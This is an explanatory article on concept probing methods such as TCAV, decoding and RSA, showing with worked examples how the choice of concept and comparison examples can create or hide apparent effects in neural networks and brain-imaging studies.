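# How the Choice of Example Inputs Changes What Concept Probes Find in Neural Networks

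## How example inputs are used to measure a concept

Concept probing is a group of methods for finding out whether a neural network has learned a property that people have a word for, such as "striped" or "false statement". A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are unlabeled, so researchers choose inputs that have the property, run them through the network, record the numbers and look for a pattern. Brain scientists use closely related methods on recordings of neural activity. In both fields, the result depends on the chosen inputs as well as the system being studied.

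### From striped images to a score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They explained the procedure with the example of testing whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras.

The researcher begins by collecting two sets of images, which together form the probe dataset. The concept examples show stripes on cloth, walls or perhaps animals. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a version in which the comparison examples are drawn at random from the network's training images. "Striped" need not be a class that the network can output, and the concept examples need not come from its training data. The sets can also be small. To test the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine, and "arms"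 scored as more important than the other concepts they tried.

Next the researcher runs every image through the network and records the output of one layer. This output is a vector of numbers called the image's activation, written f(x) for an image x. If the layer outputs a grid of positions with several values at each, the researcher flattens the grid into one vector, so 7 by 7 positions with 512 values each become 25,088 numbers. Each image is now a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector.

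A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to read a property from activations. Here it learns a flat boundary between the striped images and the comparison images, defined by a vector v and a constant b. The value v · f(x) + b should be above zero for striped images and below zero for the rest. The separation is rarely perfect, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual accuracy as 80 to 95%. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

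Some later work does not use the classifier. *ConEx* (2026), a method for marking the image regions that matter to a model's classification, computes the CAV by subtracting the mean activation of the comparison examples from that of the concept examples. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses a similar method in a language model, subtracting the average activation for 50 baseline words from the activation for a noun such as "trumpets".

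Nothing so far involves zebras. To bring them in, the researcher takes the number that the network computes for the class "zebra" just before it converts its outputs into probabilities. Call this number h. The sensitivity of a zebra image x is the rate at which h changes when the image's activation moves along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h(f(x)) lists how much h changes for a small change in each number of the activation, and its dot product with the CAV gives how much h changes for a small move along the CAV. In an invented example, the activation has only two numbers and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). A zebra image with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) has a sensitivity of 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra output. Another zebra image, with a gradient of (0.1, −0.5), has a sensitivity of 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22, so the same move lowers the zebra output.

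The TCAV score summarises the whole class:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra images)

If 80 of 100 zebra images have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so an image with a sensitivity of 0.001 adds as much as an image with a sensitivity of 10. A high score therefore means that the concept direction raises the output for most zebra images, even if only slightly. Even two random sets of images yield a CAV, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test that repeats the procedure with fresh comparison examples. Among the CAVs that passed the test, "striped" was consistently the most important concept for zebras.

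Kim and colleagues also tested the score on networks where they could check separately what the network relied on. They wrote a caption into each picture of a zebra, a cab or a cucumber and trained four networks, varying how reliable the captions were. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the caption should lose accuracy. For cabs, accuracy stayed high and so did the TCAV score of the image content. For cucumbers, both rose as the training captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that the score can track what a network uses, though the test conditions were favorable. Kim and colleagues shuffled all the other pixels in the caption examples, so the examples had little in common except the captions, whereas photographs of striped things are likely to share a good deal more than stripes.

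### Decoding and representational similarity analysis

Decoding means predicting a property of the stimulus from neural or network activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain it with an imaginary experiment in which people in a brain scanner look at two gratings with different tilts over many trials. The scanner gives one reading for each small cube of tissue (a voxel) in the primary visual cortex, so each trial becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as voxels. A linear classifier learns a boundary from some of the trials and labels the rest. This is repeated with different splits until every trial has been used as test data, and if the average accuracy is reliably above chance, the researcher concludes that the activity distinguishes the two gratings. If the voxels are replaced with the numbers in a network layer, the classifier is a probe. Its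 accuracy at telling striped images from random ones is a decoding result, whether or not the researcher also computes a TCAV score. Ritchie and colleagues stress that the classifier will use any information that separates the two conditions, and that the experimenter rarely knows which information it used.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without a classifier, by correlating the distances that each assigns to the same pairs of stimuli. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how RSA can compare a brain region with a computer model, or one species with another. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* applies the method to 24 object conditions. For each brain region, each moment of the recording and each layer of an artificial network, it measures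 how much the response patterns differ between the objects in each of the 276 possible pairs. It then compares these sets of differences by rank correlation. To look for stripes in this way, a researcher could write down the distances expected if only stripes mattered, with striped images close together and far from the others, and correlate them with the distances in the network. The correlation covers only the pairs in the chosen set.

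### Readable, represented, used

"The network has the concept of stripes" can mean that someone can read the concept from the activations, that the network represents stripes separately from whatever tends to accompany them, or that the network's output depends on stripes. Each claim needs its own evidence, but researchers often move from one to another without saying so.

Being able to read a concept from a network's activity is the weakest kind of evidence that the network uses the concept. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that a powerful enough decoder might classify images from recordings of the retina, since the retina has information about all of visual space. That would not mean the retina's purpose is to classify images.

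The claim that a network represents stripes as a distinct property is about the content of its internal states, and Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) show in *Use and usability* why correlation cannot settle it. If a state represented everything it correlates with, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, all at once. The paper sorts the notions of representation in several fields into three levels: states that carry information, states that a system could use, and states that it does use. It treats linear decoding as a typical analysis of the middle level, because later processing could plausibly use information in a linearly readable format. However, a state in a convenient format may still mix stripes with cloth.

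According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Harding's "use criterion" requires that a system perform its task using the information its activations carry about a property, so its output must depend on that information. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* similarly distinguishes information in the brain that the experimenter can receive from information that the rest of the cortex can receive.

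| Method | Claim it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding (probe accuracy) | Readable | Whether the classifier reads the concept or something that accompanies it; whether the output depends on either |
| RSA | Represented, in part: the distances follow the pattern that the concept predicts | Whether another property predicts the same distances; whether the output depends on it |
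| Sensitivity and TCAV score | Used, for the direction of the CAV | Whether that direction stands for the concept |

A probe can detect a concept in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that concept to make its predictions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to training the two separately. The network is trained on its own task, and the probe is later trained on a different task using the network's activations, so the probe's success doesn't depend on how the network makes its predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, includes the same warning and adds that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

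In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe weights heavily with those that most affect a language model's answers. They used a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of simpler features and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer of "True" or "False" responded to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the features the probe weighted heavily were not among those the answer responded to most. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random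 features. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 9%. The experiment covers only one probe in one model.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) tests 50 concepts in four families of language models. It restricts probes to directions that the later layers respond to strongly. Depending on the model, the restricted probes were 17 to 118% better at bringing out a concept in the model's text, and only 3% worse at detecting it. Two directions can therefore detect a concept almost equally well but have very different effects on the output.

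It is just as uncertain whether a network represents a concept that a probe can read from its activations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of an image classifier. For each object, such as a horse, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly marked as containing it, and used these as the concept examples for a second probe. The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes whose concept examples never showed the object averaged 74%, where guessing would give 50%. Since the second probe's concept examples contained no horses, whatever it learned from them merely accompanies horses, and this was enough for most of the accuracy. That holds even though the images were not a neutral sample, because a probe trained on horses selected them.

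TCAV has this problem in a less visible form. Its sensitivity formula measures how the output responds to a direction, but the researcher calls that direction "striped" because the concept examples had that label. As Nicolson and colleagues note, this assumes that the label completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes.

### Created and erased effects

Every number in this section depends on both the network and the examples. Belinkov writes probe performance as a function of the probe, the network, the network's training data and the probe dataset. A TCAV score depends on the network, the layer, the zebra images, the concept examples and the comparison examples. The sentence "the network is sensitive to stripes" leaves out the layer and the examples. Belinkov also observed in 2021 that the influence of the probe dataset's size and composition was not well studied.

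Leaving out the examples can mislead in two ways. The researcher may report an effect that the network does not have (a created effect) or fail to report one that it does have (an erased effect). The same arithmetic can produce both. For example, an activation might have two numbers, one for stripes and one for a property that accompanies stripes in the chosen photographs. Because the two properties occur together in those photographs, the CAV might come out as (0.6, 0.8).

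Suppose most of the concept examples show striped animals outdoors, so the accompanying property is grass, and the zebra output depends on grass but not on stripes. The gradient is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 0.8. If that holds for every zebra image, "striped" gets a TCAV score of 1 even though stripes have no effect on the output. Now suppose the concept examples are striped shirts, so the accompanying property is cloth, and the zebra output rises with stripes and falls with cloth, with a gradient of (1, −1.5). If the sensitivity is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, again for every zebra image, the score is 0 although this network does use stripes.

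Experiments where the truth is known show that the choice of examples can make a probe appear to find a concept that is absent. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a test on synthetic text with a representation that did not contain the concept. When the concept was unrelated to the property that the representation did contain, the probe scored about 50%, which is correct for an absent concept. As the concept and the property became more correlated in the data, the probe's accuracy rose. The higher accuracy was real for those examples, but it did not show that the network represented the concept.

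Nicolson and colleagues found that TCAV can give a high score to a concept the network probably doesn't use. They trained a classifier on artificial pictures in which the only red shapes were triangles, and one class consisted of pictures with striped triangles of any colour. "Red" received a high TCAV score for this class. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. In a version of the pictures where colour and shape were unrelated, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers.

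Erased effects are harder to notice because researchers have no reason to look further when a score is low. Belinkov quotes studies that take low probe accuracy as a sign that the network does not encode the property, or does not encode it in a usable way. A poor choice of examples could also cause low accuracy. To tell which cause is responsible, a researcher needs information about the network that does not come from the probe. This is why so much of the evidence comes from artificial datasets whose makers decided in advance which properties the network would need.

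## Why the examples determine the direction a probe finds

A CAV points from the comparison examples towards the concept examples, so it picks up every difference between the two sets, including those the researcher did not intend. We can calculate the size of this effect by hand in a layer with only two numbers.

### A confound in the examples

Suppose the first number in the activation is 1 if the image shows stripes and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the image shows grass and 0 otherwise. The first number is then 1 for every concept example and 0 for every comparison example. Grass appears in a fraction p of the concept examples and a fraction q of the comparison examples. If p and q differ, grass is a confound, meaning a property that varies with the concept in the chosen examples and could explain the result instead.

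The average activation is (1, p) for the concept examples and (0, q) for the comparison examples. Subtracting one from the other gives the CAV:

CAV = (1, p − q)

For a class whose output has the gradient (g1, g2), the sensitivity is therefore

S = g1 + g2(p − q)

The researcher wants to know g1, the effect of stripes. The other term is the effect of grass multiplied by the imbalance in the examples. (Scaling the CAV to length 1 would change the size of S but not its sign, so the sums here leave it out.)

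| Share of concept examples with grass (p) | Share of comparison examples with grass (q) | CAV | S for a class that reads only grass, gradient (0, 1) | S for a class that uses stripes, gradient (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (1, 0.8) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 5/6 | 1/6 | (1, 2/3) | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | (1, −0.8) | −0.8 | 2.2 |

The network is the same in every row. For the class that depends only on grass, stripes seem to raise the output when grass is common in the concept examples and to lower it when grass is common in the comparison examples. For the class that depends on stripes, the sensitivity is 1 when the examples are balanced, falls to 0 when p − q reaches 2/3, and is negative beyond that.

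Grass does not affect the CAV if it is equally common in both sets. For example, the CAV is also (1, 0) when p = q = 0.9, meaning that grass appears in nine out of ten photographs in each set.

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it gives higher values to examples of a second concept as well as its own. The CAVs in the first two rows of the table are entangled with grass.

### How counting signs magnifies small shifts

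The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's directional derivative, so a class whose images all have the gradient (1, −1.5) scores 1 when p − q is below 2/3 and 0 when it is above 2/3.

Images in a real class have different gradients, but the score can still jump. Suppose g1 is 1 for every image and g2 ranges from −1.3 to −1.6. When p − q is 0.6, the sensitivities range from 0.04 to 0.22 and the score is 1. When p − q is 0.8, they range from −0.28 to −0.04 and the score is 0. With 30 photographs in each set, replacing three in each could cause this change.

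For the class that depends only on grass, any imbalance between the two sets makes the score either 0 or 1. If 16 of the 30 concept examples and 15 of the 30 comparison examples show grass, p − q is 0.03 and the score is 1. If 14 concept examples show grass instead, the score is 0. Imbalances of this size are hard to avoid. Even if grass appears in half of all striped pictures and half of all other pictures, the proportions showing grass in two random sets of 30 will typically differ by about 0.13.

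Larger sets shrink both the imbalance and the sensitivity, but the sign is still about as likely to be positive as negative. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves a related result for CAVs from logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. As the number N of random comparison examples grows, the variance of the CAV and of each sensitivity falls in proportion to 1/N. But the variance of the TCAV score may not fall at all if some images in the class have sensitivities close to zero.

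### A distractor that is unrelated to the concept

The examples can change the direction even when p and q are equal for every other property. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows this with two channels of a brain recording. One channel picks up the signal of interest and a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, while the other picks up only the distractor.

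The same can happen in an image network. Suppose activation 1 is stripes plus brightness, and activation 2 is brightness alone. Stripes are 1 or 0, and brightness is 5 or 0. The striped set and the plain set each have one bright and one dark image. The striped images then have the activations (6, 5) and (1, 0), and the plain images have (5, 5) and (0, 0). Activation 1 alone cannot separate the two sets, because the dark striped image has a lower value than the bright plain one. Subtracting activation 2 from activation 1 gives 1 for both striped images and 0 for both plain ones, so the best linear classifier has the weights (1, −1).

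Now suppose the researcher takes all the photographs in bright light. The activations are (6, 5) for striped images and (5, 5) for plain ones. Activation 2 is the same for every image, so it cannot help to separate striped from plain. Any weight on it would only add a constant, which the classifier's constant b could cancel. A regularised classifier, whose training penalises large weights, sets that weight to zero, which gives the direction (1, 0).

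A class that depends only on activation 2, with the gradient (0, 1), has a sensitivity of −1 with the mixed photographs and 0 with the bright ones. With the mixed photographs its TCAV score is 0, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that stripes lower the class's output, which does not depend on stripes. The network and the concept are the same in both cases, and brightness is equally common in both sets of images, so the only difference is how much the brightness varies.

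One more unit of stripes changes the activation by (1, 0), and one more unit of brightness changes it by (1, 1). The step (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so it adds two units of stripes and removes one unit of brightness. The sensitivity along this step is −1 because the class responds to the removed brightness.

### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a classifier's weights a filter and distinguish them from the signal's pattern. The filter is the combination of measurements that best recovers the signal. The pattern is how much each measurement changes when the signal changes. When brightness is mixed into the measurements, the filter for stripes is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

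A measurement can therefore have a large weight without being related to the signal. In another of their examples, two conditions differ on average in channel 1 but not in channel 2. Channel 1 alone correlates with the condition at 0.83, and channel 2 alone at 0.04. The best classifier has the weights (1, 2), and its output correlates with the condition at 0.92. Channel 2 has the larger weight because it helps cancel the noise in channel 1, although it has no information about the condition.

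Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) go further in *Learning how to explain neural networks* and argue that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. To remove a distractor completely, the weights must be perpendicular to its pattern, so they have to rotate when that pattern rotates. If the signal's pattern changes instead, the classifier can often adapt by changing only the size or sign of its weights. In the brightness example, a concept with the pattern (0, 1) would need the weights (−1, 1), which are the weights for stripes with the opposite sign, even though the two concepts change different activations.

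If the noise is equally large in every direction, no choice of weights can cancel it. Kindermans and colleagues note that the smallest weight vector that recovers the signal then points along the signal's pattern. Filters and patterns point in different directions when the numbers in an activation vary together, and Haufe and colleagues say that this almost always happens in real brain recordings.

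A filter can be converted into a pattern. For a single signal, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together:

pattern ∝ Σw

In the four mixed photographs, activation 1 has a variance of 6.5, activation 2 has a variance of 6.25, and their covariance is 6.25. Multiplying the covariance matrix by w = (1, −1) gives (6.5 − 6.25, 6.25 − 6.25) = (0.25, 0), which points along (1, 0), the expected direction. This conversion assumes that the part of the activations that the signal doesn't explain is uncorrelated with the signal.

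TCAV's sensitivity formula measures how the model's output changes when an activation moves as it would if the concept became stronger. The formula therefore needs a pattern, which is the direction of that movement, but the standard procedure gives it a filter, which is a direction that separates concept examples from other inputs. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models, between a direction that separates two kinds of input and a direction along which an activation has to move for the model to treat one kind as the other.

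### Pattern-based CAVs

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose using the pattern as the CAV. A classifier predicts the label (concept or comparison) from the activation, whereas their method predicts each number in the activation from the label. The best prediction uses the covariance between that number and the label, divided by the variance of the label. For a label with two values, they prove that the result is the difference between the two average activations, so a pattern-based CAV is the same subtraction that ConEx uses. In the brightness example, this gives (3.5, 2.5) − (2.5, 2.5) = (1, 0) without a classifier.

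They tested the idea on datasets where they could compute the true direction. They added timestamps to some pictures of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated pictures of artificial birds. For each dataset, they made pairs of images with and without the concept and used the change in activation between them as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than CAVs from a support vector machine, the usual classifier for TCAV. The support vector machine was better at separating the images, so a researcher who chose between the two by accuracy would have chosen the less faithful direction.

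Pahde and colleagues also used the artificial birds to test the TCAV score. One body part defined each of the ten classes and the other parts were random, so a network that could classify the birds had to use the defining part. They measured how far the score for that part was from 0.5, which they treat as no influence. Pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum distance in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but CAVs from classifiers did not. In ResNet18, every method reached it. This distance does not show the direction of the effect, so a score of 0 for a part that the network relies on would also count as a success.

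In another test, Pahde and colleagues tried to remove an unwanted concept, a timestamp, by retraining networks with a penalty on sensitivity along its CAV. In VGG16, the share of the network's decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, but only to 54–60% with CAVs from four kinds of classifier. In the other two networks, the share barely changed with any method, falling at most from 30% to 28% in one and from 55% to 52% in the other. A better direction can therefore reduce a network's reliance on an unwanted concept, but these results do not suggest that it always does.

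Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that classifier weights are still better for detecting whether a concept is present. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026), a study of language models, uses both approaches. It defines the concept's direction as the difference of means and uses a version corrected for covariance only to measure accuracy.

Pattern-based CAVs do not remove a confound. Pahde and colleagues prove that noise leaves their CAV unchanged on average if the noise is independent of the label. Grass that appears in 90% of the concept examples and 10% of the comparison examples is not independent of the label. The CAV (1, p − q) is itself pattern-based, and it includes the whole imbalance, p − q. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

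A classifier can do better here. Suppose p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 again, but the first number in the activation is a noisy measure of stripes. If the two numbers vary independently within each set, linear discriminant analysis (the classifier in Haufe and colleagues' example with the weights (1, 2)) divides each difference in means by the variance within the sets. For grass, this gives 0.8 ÷ 0.09 = 8.9. For stripes, it gives 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the direction is about (1, 0.09). If the standard deviation is 0.5, it gives 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, so the direction is about (1, 2.2). The pattern-based CAV is (1, 0.8) on average in both cases.

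So a classifier nearly ignores the confound when the network encodes the concept cleanly, and relies on it heavily when the encoding is noisy. The researcher usually does not know which case applies. If every concept example shows grass and no comparison example does, p − q is 1 and no method can separate the two properties, even with noise-free activations. The researcher needs different examples, such as stripes without grass and grass without stripes.

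### Many directions classify the same examples

A real layer may output thousands of numbers, while a probe dataset may contain only a hundred images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each of their probes on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, and every probe classified all its training images correctly.

With 25,088 numbers per activation, a linear classifier has 25,089 adjustable numbers, counting the constant b. A hundred examples impose only a hundred conditions on them. Unless the activations are linearly dependent, a classifier can perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, in infinitely many ways.

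Suppose the direction v separates the examples, and all 100 activations have the same value along a perpendicular direction u. Adding any multiple of u to v changes every example's result by the same constant, which adjusting b can cancel. If the added part is ten times as long as v, the new direction is about 84° away from v but classifies every example as v did. The class's gradient along u could be large and of either sign, so the two directions could give opposite TCAV scores.

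The training method then determines which direction the researcher gets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. When the examples are perfectly separable, this method has no best solution, because scaling up the weights always improves the fit slightly. They report that Adam, a common training algorithm, finds markedly different directions from plain gradient descent, which tends towards the boundary with the widest margin.

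A penalty on large weights removes much of this freedom, because adding u makes the weight vector longer without improving the fit. The resulting direction is a weighted sum of differences between the examples' activations. With 100 examples, both this direction and the difference of means lie in a space of at most 99 dimensions out of 25,088. The activation differences from another hundred photographs of the same concept would span a different space, and the CAV would have to lie in that one.

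Two CAVs can also point in almost unrelated directions and still classify new images well. In an invented example, stripes move the activation by a distance of 1 in a fixed direction, and each of the activation's 25,088 numbers also varies independently between images with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the CAV is the difference between the mean activations of 50 striped and 50 plain images, its random part is about 3.2 times as long as the part due to stripes, so it lies about 72° from the stripe direction. It still classifies about 93% of new images correctly, because the random part adds only moderate noise to the result. A second CAV from 100 other images would be just as accurate and would lie about 85° from the first.

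With 5,000 images in each set, the angle to the true direction would fall to about 18°. More examples of the same kind would not reduce a confound, because p − q would stay the same. Activations in a real network do not vary independently, so the angles between its CAVs have to be measured.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why an accurate probe can lean towards directions that hardly matter to the network. They study probes that predict a quantity by linear regression, and describe the activations in terms of directions that are uncorrelated with each other. The weight on each direction is

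w = covariance with the target ÷ (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, λ is 0 and a direction with very little variance can get a huge weight.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a target whose variance is also 1, so its weight is 0.5. Another direction has a variance of 0.0001 and is unrelated to the target. In a sample of 100 examples, its covariance with the target will typically be about 0.001 by chance. Its weight is therefore 0.001 ÷ 0.0001 = 10, and the probe points almost entirely along it. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01. As λ grows further, the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a label with two values, the probe then points in the same direction as a pattern-based CAV.

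Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states, and on the language model Llama-2-7B, using people's birth years. As a reference, they also searched directly for directions along which replacing an activation's value with the value from another input changes the output correctly. In the small transformer, the probe without a penalty had by far the lowest prediction error, but the plane it found lay 89.8° from the reference plane, and moving activations within it barely changed the output. A probe with a penalty had an error about 40 times as large, but its plane lay 28.9° from the reference plane, and interventions in it worked almost as well as those in the reference plane. The small transformer's data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so chance in sampling could not have caused the difference.

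In Llama-2-7B, the probe without a penalty again had the lowest prediction error, but replacing values along its direction did not bring the model's answers any closer to the other person's birth decade. Doing the same with the best penalised probe roughly halved the error in the decade. This success is partly due to how Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty, which was by testing which one made the interventions work best. If they had chosen it by prediction error on the same data, they would have used no penalty.

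## Decoding studies in which the stimuli made or hid the effect

Psychologists were arguing about the choice of example words decades before anyone computed a CAV. An experimenter who shows people ten nouns and ten verbs usually wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. In 1973 Clark argued that the usual statistics do not support such a conclusion, because they treat the participants as a sample of people (a random effect) but treat the words as if no others existed (a fixed effect). Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

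### Why more participants do not help

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, applied the argument to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They imagine two titles for the same study. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but the standard analysis justifies only the first. In a random sample of 100 fMRI experiments, Westfall and colleagues found 63 in which the researchers used several stimuli and clearly meant to generalise beyond them. They knew of no fMRI study of a substantive question that had treated both participants and stimuli as samples.

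In simplified form, the standard model of participant i's response to stimulus j in category c is

response = β(c) + p(i, c) + noise

Here β(c) is the average response to the category and p(i, c) is how far this participant departs from it. The model assumes that every noun evokes the same response in a given participant. The random stimulus model adds a term for the individual stimulus:

response = β(c) + p(i, c) + s(j) + noise

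The term s(j) is the same for every participant. "Desk" might evoke a strong response in everyone and "spoon" a weak one.

This shared term is why extra participants do not solve the problem. Suppose n participants each see m stimuli once, half from each category. The variance of the estimated difference between the categories is

P/n + 4S/m + 4E/(nm)

where P is the variance between participants in the size of the difference, S is the variance between stimuli within a category, and E is the variance of the noise. Adding participants shrinks the first and last parts but leaves 4S/m as it was. If the ten nouns happen to include several like "desk", they will produce a high average in the thousandth participant as well as the first. The standard analysis judges its uncertainty by how much participants differ from each other. Since they all saw the same words, it misses 4S/m entirely.

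The table shows this calculation for invented values of P = 1, S = 1, E = 10 and a true difference of 0.5. A z-score is the estimated difference divided by its standard error (the square root of the variance), and researchers often treat a value above about 2 as evidence of an effect.

| Participants | Stimuli | Typical z-score, ignoring stimulus variance | Typical z-score, including it |
|---|---|---|---|
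| 20 | 20 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

With 20 stimuli, the correct z-score typically stays near 1.1 however many people take part, while the standard one keeps rising.

Real data show the same pattern. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 111 people looking at 20 faces (10 angry and 10 fearful) and three simple shapes. In the amygdala, a region that many studies link to emotion, the standard model gave a z-score of 26 for faces against shapes and 3.3 for angry against fearful faces. The random stimulus model gave 2.8 and 0.7. The estimated differences hardly changed, but their uncertainty grew. Across 100 brain regions, the number with a z-score above 3 fell from 59 to 2 for faces against shapes, and from 27 to none for angry against fearful faces. Even the fusiform face area, which had the highest z-score for faces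 under the standard model (31), no longer showed a reliable difference. Its response varies so much from face to face that 20 faces give only a rough estimate of its average response.

Part of this fall may be overcorrection. In simulations with 16 stimuli and no real variance between them, the random stimulus model still lowered z-scores by about 18%. Many of the experiments also showed everyone the stimuli in the same order, so the model counts effects of order as effects of the stimuli. However, a comparison within one task supports the main explanation. The average z-score fell by only 4% for arithmetic problems, which were drawn from a pool of more than 7,000, but by 45% for stories, where nearly everyone heard the same six.

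Westfall and colleagues recommend using as many stimuli as is feasible, because the number needed depends on how much the stimuli vary. With moderate stimulus variance in their simulations, the z-score fell by 67% for 16 stimuli and 64 participants, but by 17% for 64 stimuli and 16 participants. With high variance, the reductions for the same two designs were 81% and 41%. At the usual 5% threshold, the standard model produced false positives in up to 65% of simulated experiments.

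These analyses compared average activity, but decoding accuracy has the same problem. If every participant saw the same stimuli, a test across participants shows only that decoding would probably succeed in new people who see those stimuli. Similarly, if TCAV's significance test draws new comparison examples but keeps the same concept examples, it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other concept examples.

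### Good and bad examples of a beach

Stimuli can also hide an effect. Torralbo, Walther and colleagues (2013), in *Good Exemplars of Natural Scene Categories Elicit Clearer Patterns than Bad Exemplars*, compared pictures that people found typical of their category with ones they found untypical. They collected 4,025 photographs of beaches, city streets, forests, highways, mountains and offices, and asked online raters to score from 1 to 5 how well each picture represented its category. After a second round of rating, they kept 60 good and 60 bad pictures per category, with average ratings of 4.7 and 2.9. Nine participants who saw the pictures for a fraction of a second named the category correctly for 92% of the good ones and 66% of the bad ones.

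The same people also viewed the pictures in a scanner, in blocks of ten pictures from one category. Torralbo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on some scanning runs with good pictures and tested it on others, and did the same for the bad pictures. They excluded one participant who moved too much, which left eight. Guessing would give 16.7% accuracy.

| Brain region | Accuracy with good pictures | Accuracy with bad pictures |
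|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex (V1) | 27% | 17% |
| Parahippocampal place area | 32% | 22% |
| Retrosplenial cortex | 29% | 20% |
| Lateral occipital complex | 18% | 18% |
| Fusiform face area | 16% | 19% |

With good pictures, accuracy was reliably above chance in V1, the retrosplenial cortex and the parahippocampal place area, which responds strongly to scenes. With bad pictures, it was above chance only in the parahippocampal place area, so a researcher who had used only the bad set would have found no sign of scene categories in the other two regions. A weaker overall response to the bad pictures cannot explain this, because activity was about equal for the two sets in those two regions and higher for the bad pictures in the parahippocampal place area.

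The likely cause is that bad examples differ more from each other. Torralbo and colleagues found that edges and textures varied more among the bad pictures than the good ones in all six categories, and colours varied more in four. The average of the 60 good mountain pictures shows a recognisable peak, while the average of the bad ones shows little structure. In a simulation of the experiment, doubling the variance within each category was enough to lower decoding accuracy.

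Suppose the average activations for two categories differ by 1, and individual activations have a variance of 0.25 around each average. A boundary halfway between the averages classifies about 84% of inputs correctly. If the variance doubles to 0.5, the same boundary classifies only 76% correctly, even though the averages are the same.

V1 responds mainly to local features such as edges, so its 27% may come from the similar layout of typical mountains or streets. Using only typical pictures can make a region seem to represent a category when it represents a layout that typical members share. The result therefore does not show that typical pictures give a more accurate answer than untypical ones. Torralbo and colleagues accept that their results fit both an explanation based on simple visual features and one based on a category prototype.

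### Decoders that recognise the picture

Torralbo and colleagues showed each picture only once in the scanner, so their classifier could not succeed by recognising pictures from its training data. Many studies using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, lack this protection. In *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025) examined a public dataset in which ten people each saw 72 pictures 72 times. The pictures belong to six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects.

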